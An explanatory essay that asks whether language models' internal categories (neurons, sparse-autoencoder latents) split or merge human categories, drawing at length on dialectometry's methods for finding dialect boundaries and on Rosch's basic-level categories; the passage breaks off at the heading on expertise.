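# Whether AI models' concepts match the granularity of human categories

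## What it means for a model to split or merge human categories

The category "bird" covers thousands of species, and most people would put both robins and penguins in it. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large sample of it. In the process, it also comes to treat some things alike and others differently, but without being given a list of categories, so its groups may or may not match human ones. This matters to researchers who study the inside of these models because they describe what they find in human words. For example, labeling part of a model "bird" is misleading if that part responds only to songbirds.

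People would sort a robin, a penguin, a bat, a seal, a hammer and a saw into birds, mammals and tools. A model might keep the robin and the penguin in separate groups, which would make its categories finer than the human ones. It might put all four animals in one group, which would make them coarser. Or it might put the robin with the bat, because both fly, and the penguin with the seal, because both swim. Each of those groups mixes a bird with a mammal, so the model's categories would cut across the human ones and be neither finer nor coarser.

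### Partitions, refinement and granularity

A partition divides a set of items into groups that do not overlap and together include every item. Partition A refines partition B if every group of A lies inside one group of B. A model splits human categories into narrower groups when its partition refines the human one, and merges them when the human partition refines the model's.

Partition A refines partition B exactly when every pair of items that shares a group in A also shares one in B. In the example, people group the robin with the penguin, while the flyers-and-swimmers model groups it with the bat instead. Each joins a pair that the other separates, so neither partition refines the other, and the two are incomparable. A model that split the birds but merged the mammals with the tools would also be incomparable with the human scheme, though in that case one could still point to where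 it is finer and where it is coarser.

Granularity is how finely a set of categories divides a set of things. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, put a number on it: how much one learns about which item is meant on being told only its group. For a set X of |X| items in groups of sizes |C_c|, the amount in bits is

$$I(X;C)=\log_2|X|-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|C_c|\log_2|C_c|$$

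One big group gives zero. Six groups of one item each give log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. The partitions in the example fall in between:

| Groups | Relation to the human categories | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin / bat, seal / hammer, saw | the human categories | 1.58 |
| robin / penguin / bat, seal / hammer, saw | finer | 1.92 |
| robin, penguin, bat, seal / hammer, saw | coarser | 0.92 |
| robin, bat / penguin, seal / hammer, saw | incomparable | 1.58 |

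Splitting a group always raises the score, but the flyers-and-swimmers partition has the same score as the human one. Two sets of categories can therefore have equal granularity and still differ on where a penguin belongs, and counting groups would not reveal that difference.

Partitions simplify how people categorize. Bittner and Smith, in *A Theory of Granular Partitions*, describe sorting as using a grid of labelled cells, as when a technician sorts bacteria into species and subspecies. People have several such grids for the same things. They can classify a robin as a robin, a bird or an animal, so a model's categories can be finer than one of these levels and coarser than another. The boundaries of human categories are also fuzzy. In ratings from 1973 that Shani and colleagues reuse, the robin is a typical bird and the bat an atypical one, which a strict partition into birds and mammals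 cannot represent.

### Activation vectors and why they are hard to read

A language model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old. The list at a given point is called an activation vector. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* notes that each neuron (a unit that outputs one of these numbers) does simple arithmetic, but that it is unclear why this arithmetic produces the behaviour people see.

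The obvious place to look for "bird" would be a single neuron. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, looked at the neurons of a small language model and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. A common explanation starts from features, meaning properties of the input that the model itself represents. If each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, then an activation vector **x** is roughly a weighted sum of directions:

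$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant offset. The formula doesn't require a direction to correspond to a single neuron, and there can be more directions than neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

A small example adapted from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how a network can crowd features together. Suppose a network stores two features, "mentions a bird" and "is in French", each either 0 or 1, in a single number, h = bird − French. A value of 1 means a bird, −1 means French, and 0 means neither. The scheme fails only for French text about birds, where the two features cancel and h is again 0. If the features are independent and each occurs in one text in a hundred, this happens in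 one text in ten thousand. A network can therefore crowd features together with few errors when they are sparse, that is, rarely present. However, anyone who inspects h alone finds a single number with two unrelated meanings.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Even without superposition, two features at right angles to each other can both affect every neuron if their directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes.

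### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. Researchers collect activation vectors from one place in the model while it processes a large body of text, and train the SAE on those. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector of n numbers and returns M numbers, with M much larger than n, and the decoder tries to get the original vector back:

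$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the M units is a latent. The function σ sets weak values to zero, and a latent is active on an input when its value stays above zero. Each latent also has its own direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, and the decoder sums the directions of the active latents, weighted by their values. This is the weighted sum from before, with latents in place of features. Whether a given latent corresponds to a feature is an open question, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" to distinguish the learned directions from the features that the model may have.

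Training minimises a loss with two terms. In the version that McDougall and colleagues start from, it is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\lVert\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_0$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is λ times the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues used an older penalty, on the sum of the latents' values instead of their number, but it also balances accurate reconstruction of the activation against using fewer active latents. No term refers to meaning or to any human category. A person or another model names each latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it is active and describing what they have in common.

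Bricken and colleagues used a simple encoder in their sparse autoencoder (SAE), although stronger methods for finding sparse descriptions exist, because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder resembles the model's own layers, so the model can plausibly detect whatever the encoder can. Shi and colleagues consider this argument from resemblance untested.

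The user chooses two settings, the width and L0. The width, or dictionary size, is the number of latents M. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. The user can adjust L0 by changing λ or, as McDougall and colleagues do, by setting a target and using a loss that penalizes departures from it. For one mid-sized model, the download page of Google's *Gemma Scope 2* offers widths of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, and L0 values from 10 to 150. Google generally recommends one of the two middle widths and an L0 between 30 and 60, and suggests browsing the latents to see what kinds of feature appear at each width. With a width of 64,000 and an L0 of 50, fewer than one in a thousand latents is active on an input, on average.

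Researchers choose the width of a dictionary without knowing how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues use separate symbols for the two numbers, because a dictionary with a million latents isn't evidence that the model has a million features. Latents also don't sort things into separate groups. Dozens are active at once, and a robin could activate one latent for birds and another for things found in gardens. Comparing latents with human categories therefore requires a rule for turning these overlapping sets into groups, and the choice of rule can affect the result.

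### The model, the dictionary and the behaviour

The claim that a model splits the category of birds can be about the model's own features, the latents in a dictionary trained on its activations, or its answers, and it can be true of one of these but false of the others.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a dictionary whose categories differ from those of the model it describes. In the example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so it needs only one. Both can reconstruct the activation, but the sparsity penalty falls from 2λ to λ, so training favours the combinations. Someone who saw only the larger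 dictionary would conclude that the network has a category for "blue square" and none for "blue", even though the network is the same in both cases.

Models can merge and split categories themselves, so the dictionary does not cause every mismatch. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata trained versions of an image-recognition network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, and in the larger ones it was replaced by many neurons for specific cars. A dictionary that lumped all cars together would describe the small network correctly. Similarly, Shi and colleagues treat a latent that mixes correlated features as an error only if the model keeps those features apart, and a good reconstruction does not show whether it does.

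Cammarata argues more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for many polysemantic neurons, and that researchers can often read neurons directly. Other work from 2026 supports this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If these findings hold up, neurons offer a check on the dictionary that doesn't require choosing a width. But the problem of granularity remains, because whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one takes to be a single concept, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*.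 For example, a person without the word "bird" would say that a neuron for robins and penguins has two meanings instead of one.

A dictionary can contain many fine distinctions between activations that make almost no difference to the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary that used 593 latents in the neighbourhood of one direction along which activations varied a great deal. When experimenters replaced the values along that direction with values from other inputs, the model's output barely changed, except at the first position in the text. A second dictionary, whose training also took the model's output into account, used two latents there. Shi and colleagues accordingly grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The claim that some decoder can tell robins from penguins using the activations is at the bottom, and the claim that editing the difference changes the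 model's answers is near the top.

Studies that compare models with people often look only at a model's embeddings, the vectors it assigns to items, or only at its behaviour. Shani and colleagues grouped 1,049 everyday items by their embeddings, so they had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compares the examples that models and people name for 187 everyday categories. Anyone who can send a model questions can study its behaviour, but the resulting groups depend on the questions. For example, robins and penguins fall into the same group if the question is "does it have feathers?" but into different groups if it is "can it fly?"

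Ontology identification is the problem of connecting a goal stated in human categories to an AI's representation of the world, which may change. For example, if the goal is to protect birds but the AI sorts animals into flyers and swimmers, someone has to work out which animals in each group the goal covers.

Telling whether a model splits or merges human categories requires first finding the borders of the model's own categories. Linguists have long had a similar task with dialects. They record many small differences in words and sounds between places, without knowing in advance how many dialects there are. The areas they find may match the regions that speakers have names for, divide them, or cut across them. In some places, speech changes gradually from village to village with no border. Dialectometry, the measurement of aggregate differences between local speech varieties, developed around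 this problem.

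## How dialectometry draws boundaries from measured differences

Linguists who map dialects have traditionally worked from surveys. A fieldworker visits many places, asks the same questions in each, such as what people call a bullock or how they pronounce "car", and writes down the answers. For each question, the linguist tries to draw a line on the map, called an isogloss, between the places where people give one answer and the places where they give another. One isogloss runs north to south through New England and separates speakers who pronounce the r in "car" from those further east who drop it.

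Isoglosses don't mark out dialects by themselves, because they "rarely coincide along their whole extent", as the linguist Leonard Bloomfield wrote in a passage quoted in *Gabmap*, a description of a web tool for analysing dialects. Kessler lists further difficulties in *Computational dialectology in Irish Gaelic*. Isoglosses can cross, so that one groups two villages together and another separates them. Sometimes the variants are so mixed that no line separates them, and some questions don't apply everywhere, since a village has no pronunciation for a word it doesn't use. Where speech changes gradually, neighbouring villages may barely differ even though the two ends of the chain, such as southern Italian and northern French, differ a great deal. In the nineteenth century, the philologist Gaston Paris concluded from such problems that the idea of a dialect boundary was ill-defined.

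Experts drew boundaries anyway, by deciding which isoglosses counted. Nerbonne, Heeringa and colleagues point out in *Dialectology for Computational Linguists* that there are tens of thousands to choose from. They quote a later dialectologist, Bill Kretzschmar, as saying that when Hans Kurath, the leading American in the field, divided up a region, he "only needed to find diagnostic isoglosses to match his perceptions". Kurath had long experience, and his areas may well have been right. But nobody else could repeat the procedure, and an isogloss chosen because it fits an expected area is poor evidence for that area.

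### From survey answers to distances

Dialectometry uses the same surveys but keeps all the answers, in a table with a row for each place and a column for each question. In the invented example below, each letter stands for a word, and the number in brackets is how many of the 100 places in the survey use it.

| Village | "bullock" | "cattle" | "sell" | "eel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | A (95) | A (90) | B (4) | A (80) |
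| Q | A (95) | A (90) | A (96) | A (80) |
| R | A (95) | B (10) | B (4) | A (80) |

Jean Séguy, who worked on the dialect atlas of Gascony in the early 1970s, measured the distance between two places as the share of questions on which they differed. P differs from Q on one question in four, so their distance is 0.25. The distance from P to R is also 0.25, and from Q to R it is 0.5. Each question has the same weight, so nobody has to decide which is most important.

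Hans Goebl, who took up Séguy's ideas, argued for giving rare forms more weight. P and Q share the word for "cattle" that 90 places use, which is weak evidence of any special connection between them. P and R share a word for "sell" that only four places use. Goebl's weighting therefore puts P closer to R than to Q, although the plain count makes the two distances equal. Other dialectologists have recommended discarding rare forms as noise. Nerbonne, Heeringa and colleagues side with Goebl, citing a study in which removing rare forms made the results worse, but they add that the question has had far too little research.

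Counting works well for words, since two villages either use the same word or they don't. Pronunciations can be nearly the same, and edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, measures how nearly. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of sounds that turns one pronunciation into the other. For example, some Dutch speakers pronounce *melk* ("milk") as it is spelled, and others put a short vowel, written ə, before the k:

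| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| melk | m | e | l | – | k |
| melək | m | e | l | ə | k |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One insertion divided by five aligned slots gives a word distance of 0.20. The distance between two places is the average of the word distances for all the words in the survey.

Gooskens and Heeringa (2004), in *Perceptive evaluation of Levenshtein dialect distance measurements using Norwegian dialect data*, divide each word's distance by the number of slots so that every word counts equally, since long words have more chances to differ than short ones. However, Heeringa, Kleiweg and colleagues (2006), in *Evaluation of String Distance Algorithms for Dialectology*, found that distances without the division matched listeners' perceptions better.

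Another choice is how much each operation adds to the distance. If every operation adds the same amount, replacing one vowel with a very similar one counts as much as replacing it with an s. Kessler tried a finer scale that scored each pair of sounds on twelve phonetic properties, but it was slightly worse than equal weights at reproducing the distances obtained by counting isoglosses. Kessler notes that the scale puts s closer to g than to h, although s has often turned into h in the history of languages and, to Kessler's knowledge, never into g.

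Later researchers took the costs from the data. Wieling and Nerbonne (2009), in *Bipartite spectral graph partitioning for clustering dialect varieties*, first align all the words using equal costs for the permitted matches. They then compute, for each pair of sounds x and y, how much more often the two line up than chance would predict:

$$\text{PMI}(x,y)=\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The higher a pair's value, the less substituting one for the other adds to the distance between two words. The procedure then aligns the words again with the new weights and repeats the cycle until nothing changes, which took 12 rounds in the Dutch data.

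### Building a tree and choosing where to cut it

The usual way to turn distances into dialect areas is hierarchical clustering. Here are the distances, in percent, between five Dutch places:

| | Haarlem | Delft | Hattem | Lochem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouw | 41 | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| Haarlem | | 16 | 34 | 36 |
| Delft | | | 37 | 38 |
| Hattem | | | | 20 |

The algorithm finds the smallest distance in the table, which is 16, and joins Haarlem and Delft into one group. It then calculates the distance from this group to every other place, commonly by taking the average. Hattem is 34 from Haarlem and 37 from Delft, so it is 35.5 from the pair. The smallest remaining distance is 20, between Hattem and Lochem, so they form a second pair. The two pairs are on average 36.25 apart and join next. Grouw, in Friesland, joins last, at a distance of 44.

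These mergers form a tree, with the height of each branching point equal to the distance at which the groups joined. To get dialect areas, the analyst cuts the tree at some height and keeps the groups that have formed below it:

| Height of the cut | Groups |
|---|---|
| 40 | Grouw / Haarlem, Delft, Hattem, Lochem |
| 30 | Grouw / Haarlem, Delft / Hattem, Lochem |
| 18 | Grouw / Haarlem, Delft / Hattem / Lochem |

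Each row is a partition that refines the one above it. The tree contains all of these partitions, so it has no single granularity, and the number of dialects it shows depends on the height at which someone cuts it. The wide gap between the mergers at 20 and 36.25 is a reason to prefer three groups here, but the algorithm doesn't require that choice. Goebl favoured trees for dialects because dialects nest. For instance, the speech of the city of Freiburg is a kind of Low Alemannic, which is a kind of Alemannic, which is a kind of Southern German.

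Kessler's 1995 study was the first to apply edit distance to dialects. The data came from Heinrich Wagner's atlas of Irish, which covers 86 sites in Ireland and includes material from the Isle of Man and seven sites in Scotland. Most of the speakers were over seventy and had not spoken Irish since their youth, so the atlas roughly reconstructs the language as it was around 1900. Kessler used about 4,500 transcribed forms for 51 of the atlas's concepts.

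For comparison with edit distance, Kessler worked through the 51 concepts by hand and found 3,337 features on which at least two sites differed. The share of these features on which two sites differ gives an isogloss-based distance between them. Edit distance with all edits weighted equally correlated with this distance at 0.95, compared with 0.84 for checking only whether two sites use the same word. Because both measures came from the same transcriptions, the high correlation shows that edit distance is a good shortcut for counting isoglosses, but not that either measure finds the dialects speakers would recognise.

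Both measures grouped the Scottish sites separately from the Irish ones. Within Ireland, both put the Ulster sites in one group and the rest in another, which then divided into Connacht and Munster. Everyone already treated these three provinces as the main dialect areas, and Kessler's procedure found them without any information about where the sites were. The result also bore on a dispute, because it placed Connacht with Munster, while one earlier authority had grouped it with Ulster.

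Two places fitted badly. Kessler scored how well each site belonged to its group by comparing its average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

$$s = 1-\frac{a}{b}\quad\text{if } a<b$$

A score near 1 means that a site clearly belongs in its assigned group, and a score of 0 means that it is equally close to both groups. The Isle of Man scored below 0.06, and one of the two measures grouped it with Scotland and the other with Ireland. Rathlin Island, off the Ulster coast, scored below 0.09, and authorities disagree about whether its speech is Irish or Scottish. The clustering had to assign both islands to a group, and the resulting map alone does not show that these assignments were nearly arbitrary.

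The divisions within each province were unstable. Kessler attributes this to having only 51 concepts, because small differences between dialects take more data to measure than large ones. Séguy had suggested that about a hundred concepts are needed, and *Gabmap* recommends a hundred or so words at a few dozen sites or more. The amount of data therefore limits how fine a division one can defend.

### Testing whether a border is real

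Clustering produces groups even when the data contain none. If eight villages lie in a row from west to east, and the dialect distance between any two is the number of steps between them, they form an even continuum with no border. Clustering by averages, with ties settled from west to east, still joins the villages into pairs, then the pairs into two groups of four at a height of 2, and those groups only at a height of 4. The result looks like a clear border between the fourth and fifth villages. If the distance between the second and third villages were slightly smaller, the same procedure would put the border one village further east.

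Real data show the same instability. *Projecting Dialect Distances to Geography*, by Nerbonne, Kleiweg and colleagues, reports two tables of distances between Bulgarian sites that correlated at 0.97 but produced substantially different groups. This happens because the algorithm always merges the closest pair, so a tiny change in the distances can alter which pair it merges, and every later merger depends on the earlier ones.

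One remedy, bootstrapping, is to cluster many times on slightly different data. From a survey of 201 words, the analyst draws 201 at random, allowing repeats, so some words count twice or more and others drop out. The analyst recomputes the distances, builds a tree, records every group in it, and repeats the process with a new draw. After a hundred or more rounds, the analyst builds a final tree using only the groups that appeared in most of the trees. Another remedy is to keep all the words but add a small random amount to every distance before each round, such as up to half the standard deviation of the distances. This also works when the words behind the distances are unavailable.

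Nerbonne, Kleiweg and colleagues applied both methods to data from 186 sites across Germany, and the results correlated at 0.997. In one of their example trees, the villages of Borstendorf and Gornsdorf were grouped together in every round, while some other groups appeared in just over half of the rounds. Unlike a single clustering, such a tree lets a reader see which borders to trust.

Repeating the clustering doesn't correct for the algorithm's biases, though. When two groups merge, one version of averaging gives every place equal weight, and another gives both groups equal weight regardless of size. On the German data, weighting groups equally separated Bavaria from the southwest and weighting places equally did not, yet both results were stable. Other rules have stronger biases. If the distance between two groups is the distance between their closest members, a single village halfway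 between two dialects can make them merge. Ward's method, which keeps the variation inside groups low, tends to make groups of similar size.

Prokić and Nerbonne (2009), in *Recognizing Groups Among Dialects*, ran nine algorithms on the same data, 156 words from 197 sites in Bulgaria. Traditional scholarship divides Bulgarian into western and eastern dialects, along a line where the pronunciation of an old Slavic vowel changes, and divides each half into three zones. Three algorithms were unsuitable for the data. The other six all found the division between west and east, but Prokić and Nerbonne could not confidently assert any finer division.

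The study shows that the overall similarity of the dialects supports two groups much better than six. The six traditional zones could still be real, because dialectologists defined them by particular sounds, and an average over 156 words can hide a difference that a few sounds mark clearly.

A border can also be stable because of how the data was recorded. *An Aggregate Analysis of Pronunciation in the Goeman-Taeldeman-Van Reenen-Project Data* (2007) examines a survey of 613 places in the Netherlands and Belgium, and notes that the transcriptions from Belgium differ substantially from those from the Netherlands. If fieldworkers in one country write down finer details of sound than those in the other, a border will appear between the countries even if people on both sides talk alike. Drawing the words again at random wouldn't remove this border, because the difference in transcription affects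 words throughout the survey. Wieling and Nerbonne left out the 189 Belgian places to avoid this problem.

### Areas and continua

Séguy thought that dialect boundaries were meaningless and that similarity between places was a matter of degree. Many dialectometrists have agreed, and they can use multidimensional scaling, which doesn't assume groups. It gives each place a position in two or three dimensions, so that the distances between positions match the measured differences in speech as closely as possible. The places spread out evenly if speech changes gradually, and form separate clumps if there are distinct dialects.

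In 1999, Nerbonne and two colleagues coloured each place on the map by turning its three coordinates into amounts of red, green and blue. Three dimensions accounted for 80 to 90% of the variation in their data. Heeringa made a map of this kind for Dutch from the pronunciations of 125 words at 360 sites. It has regions of fairly uniform colour that shade into one another. Nerbonne, Heeringa and colleagues prefer this to hard lines, which suggest that a traveller could pass from one dialect to another in a single step. Leinonen's analysis of Swedish described the dialects as a continuum with no distinct areas.

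By contrast, when Prokić and Nerbonne applied multidimensional scaling to their 197 Bulgarian sites, they saw two separate clumps, one for the west and one for the east. This is better evidence for a border than a tree is, because the method could just as well have shown an even spread.

One language can therefore have both dialect areas and continua. Nerbonne, Kleiweg and colleagues draw maps with a border between every pair of neighbouring places. The border is darker the higher up the tree the two places join, on average over all the rounds. Such a map can show a dark line between two villages that hardly differ, if the villages on one side resemble each other more than they resemble those on the other. Finding this border requires comparing many places at once, because someone walking from one village to the next would not notice it.

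### Finding groups together with the features that define them

An average distance shows that two areas differ, but not how. Kessler's groups, for example, don't identify the sounds that distinguish Ulster. Researchers used to look for such features after forming the groups. Wieling and Nerbonne instead used bipartite spectral graph partitioning, which groups the places and the features in a single step.

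They took the pronunciations of Delft as a reference point and recorded, for each of 423 other Dutch places, which of 957 sound correspondences occurred there, such as a d in one place where the other has a w. Their small example has four places and three correspondences. Vaals and Sittard are in Limburg, in the south, and Appelscha and Oudega are in Friesland, in the north. A 1 means that the correspondence occurs:

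| Place | A vowel change | d and w | An added ə |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaals | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sittard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Appelscha | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Oudega | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Call this table A. The method first reduces the influence of places with many correspondences and of correspondences that occur in many places, by dividing each entry by the square root of its row total times its column total. In matrix form, with the row totals in D₁ and the column totals in D₂, this is

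$$A_n=D_1^{-1/2}\,A\,D_2^{-1/2}$$

The entries for the first two correspondences, which occur in two places each, become 0.50, and those for the added ə, which occurs in all four, become 0.35. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then breaks the table into patterns, each of which gives a score to every place and every correspondence. The strongest pattern only reflects how common things are, so the method uses the next one. After rescaling, it gives these scores:

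| Vaals | Sittard | Appelscha | Oudega | Vowel change | d and w | Added ə |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Items with similar scores go into the same group. The Limburg places end up with the d and w correspondence, and the Frisian places with the vowel change. The added ə scores 0 because it occurs everywhere. The final step must still assign it to a group, and happens to put it with Limburg. The analyst must choose the number of groups in advance, so this method doesn't determine the right granularity either.

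On the full data, the groups formed sensible regions. To find the most important correspondences in each group, Wieling and Nerbonne looked for ones that occur in most of its places and seldom elsewhere. The calculation must also account for the group's size. If a correspondence occurs in 20 places, 18 of them in a group that contains 95% of all the places in the survey, it isn't distinctive of that group, because one would expect 19 by chance.

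### Checking the measurements against speakers

An expert's map is a useful check on computed areas, but if the two disagree, the map could be wrong. Gooskens and Heeringa asked speakers instead. They played recordings of the same fable, "The North Wind and the Sun", in 15 Norwegian dialects to a group of 16 to 27 school pupils in each of the 15 places where the dialects are spoken. The pupils rated how far each recording was from their own dialect on a scale from 1 (similar) to 10 (not similar). Norway suited the test because people there use their dialects in public life and can comfortably read a text aloud in them.

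The ratings correlated with edit distances at 0.80. That figure is inflated because it includes each dialect's distance to itself, which is always zero by measurement and nearly always low in the ratings. Without those 15 cases, the correlation was 0.67, so edit distance accounted for a little under half of the variation in the ratings.

Some of the gap comes from the listeners. Pupils in Bergen rated the Trondheim recording 7.8, while pupils in Trondheim rated the Bergen recording 8.6, and no measure that gives a single distance for each pair can match both. The measurements also grouped Trondheim with the dialects of the southeast, whereas the ratings grouped it with its geographical neighbours. Gooskens and Heeringa suspect that pupils recognised the city's dialect and let their knowledge of geography influence their ratings. The measurements also leave out intonation, an important marker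 of Norwegian dialects. But when Gooskens and Heeringa removed intonation from the recordings by flattening the pitch, the correlation fell slightly, to 0.62, perhaps because the speech sounded odd and pupils rated it more cautiously.

Agreement was closer in a later study of foreign accents in English by Wieling and colleagues. A version of edit distance with weights learned from data correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.81, close to the 0.84 agreement between individual listeners and the rest.

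### Where a dialect becomes a language

People also divide speech at a coarser level, into languages. A common criterion is whether speakers understand each other, but understanding can go only one way, usually because speakers of a small language hear a lot of a large one. Researchers could in principle test people who have never heard the other language, but such people are almost impossible to find because some languages are used as a common language over wide areas, according to *A Computational Model for the Assessment of Mutual Intelligibility Among Closely Related Languages* (2024). Jarek Weckwerth argued in a comment on Language Log (2025) that understanding in a dialect continuum is always partial, so any cut-off is arbitrary.

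Wichmann, in *How to Distinguish Languages and Dialects* (2019), argues that a cut-off between languages and dialects can be non-arbitrary if the measured distances have a gap. Wichmann used lists of up to 40 basic words for 5,800 varieties from around the world. To measure the distance between two varieties, he took the edit distance between their forms of each word, divided it by the length of the longer form, and averaged the results over the list. Within a language family, these distances tended to cluster around a low value and a high value, with fewer in between. Wichmann treated the low cluster as pairs of dialects and the high cluster as pairs of languages, fitted a bell curve to each, and noted where the curves crossed. The average crossing point over 15 families was 0.51.

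| Pair | Distance | Verdict at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Bosnian and Croatian | 0.13 | dialects |
| Hindi and Urdu | 0.43 | dialects |
| Danish and Swedish | 0.49 | dialects |
| Cairo and Moroccan Arabic | 0.58 | languages |
| Catalan and Spanish | 0.66 | languages |

By this standard, *Ethnologue*, a widely used catalogue of languages, divides speech too finely. It lists about 3% of the related pairs that Wichmann examined as separate languages even though they fall below the cut-off, and only 0.1% as one language even though they fall above it.

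The crossing point varied widely around the average, from 0.27 for the North Halmaheran languages of Indonesia to 0.73 for the Western Fly languages of New Guinea. Two varieties at a distance of 0.5 would therefore count as separate languages in the first family and as dialects in the second. In three of the 15 families, three curves fitted better than two, which suggests more than two levels. The average also depends on the method. It was 0.57 when Wichmann drew random samples of pairs from all the families together, and UnHerd's *What is the difference between a language and a dialect?* (2019) quotes an earlier value of 0.48. That small change is enough to turn Danish and Swedish from two dialects into two languages.

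Wichmann also concedes that the valley may come from how linguists collected the word lists. Someone surveying dialects chooses how far apart the sampled villages are, and someone surveying a language family may take one list per language. If both avoid intermediate cases, the data will have a gap even where speech has none. Random resampling can't rule this out, because it draws on the same lists. Wichmann suggests computer simulations as a test, and elsewhere proposes sampling speech at the points of a fine geographical grid, which would remove such choices.

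Linguasphere, which maintains a register of the world's languages, objects that 0.51 is a less clean boundary than many people imagine. It classifies speech in several layers instead of drawing a single border, so Danish and Swedish can be separate at one layer and grouped together at the next, like branches of a cluster tree before anyone cuts it at a single level.

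## Choosing the human categories to compare against

*Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) distinguished three levels at which people classify objects: subordinate (kitchen chair), basic (chair) and superordinate (furniture). Anyone comparing a model with people has to choose one of these levels, and also whose categories to use, since experts and speakers of other languages divide things differently.

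### The basic level

Narrow categories let people predict more about an object, but broad ones spare them distinctions they don't need. Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level is the best compromise, because it is the broadest level at which a category's members still share many attributes. They expressed this through cue validity, the probability that something with a given attribute belongs to a given category. A seat and a back are strong cues for "chair". They are weaker cues for "kitchen chair", because living-room chairs have them too, and they don't count towards "furniture", because lamps lack them. The sum of the cue validities of all the attributes that a category's members share should be highest at the basic level.

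To test this, the researchers gave 200 students the names of objects and a little over a minute per name to write down attributes. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. Seven judges then corrected the lists. These are some of the resulting counts, averaged over several names at the middle and bottom levels:

| Example of the three levels | Top | Middle | Bottom |
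|---|---|---|---|
| furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| tool, saw, hack saw | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| vehicle, car, sports car | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| bird, sparrow, song sparrow | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

For furniture and tools, nearly all the gain comes between the top and middle levels. Vehicles gain more than the others between the middle and bottom levels, but only half as much as they gain between the top and middle.

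Other experiments pointed to the same level without relying on lists of attributes. When students described the movements they make when using an object, they had about 12 in common for a chair or a table but only one for furniture. In another experiment, students saw the average of two outlines. They could name the object 78% of the time if both outlines showed the same kind of object, such as chairs, but did no better than chance at identifying the category if the outlines showed different kinds of furniture and neither was recognisable.

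People also recognized objects fastest at the basic level, and young children could sort by it before they could sort reliably by broader categories. Students who heard a name and then saw a picture took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic name such as "chair", 591 for "furniture" and 659 for "living-room chair". Three-year-olds who had to pick the two pictures of the same kind out of three were right 99% of the time when the pair shared a basic category, such as two cats. They were right 55% of the time when the pair shared only a broader category, such as two different animals shown with a vehicle. Guessing would give 33%. Adults who named pictures freely used the basic name nearly 99% of the time, even when the set contained two kinds of chair and "chair" did not distinguish them.

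For birds, fish and trees, the students' basic level was more general than the researchers had expected. It was "bird", for example, rather than "sparrow" or "eagle". The students listed 14 attributes for "bird" and added only two for "sparrow", "small" and "brown". The researchers had expected the more specific level because anthropologists had found that people in traditional societies treat kinds such as oak and maple as the natural groups.

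This complicates the earlier example of sorting six things into birds, mammals and tools. "Bird" is a basic category for the students, but "tool" and "mammal" are superordinate, with basic categories such as "hammer" and "saw" or "dog" and "cat" below them. A model that separated hammers from saws but kept all birds together might therefore seem to have uneven granularity, even though it was following the human basic level throughout.

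Penguins are a further exception. Rosch and colleagues suggested that a very unusual member of a category can form a separate class at the same level, so that people see a penguin first as a penguin and only then as a bird. Murphy and Brownell later confirmed that people are faster to verify that a picture shows a penguin than that it shows a bird. A model that kept penguins apart from other birds would thus match people's recognition speeds, but not their answers when asked whether a penguin is a bird.

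### How expertise changes the preferred level

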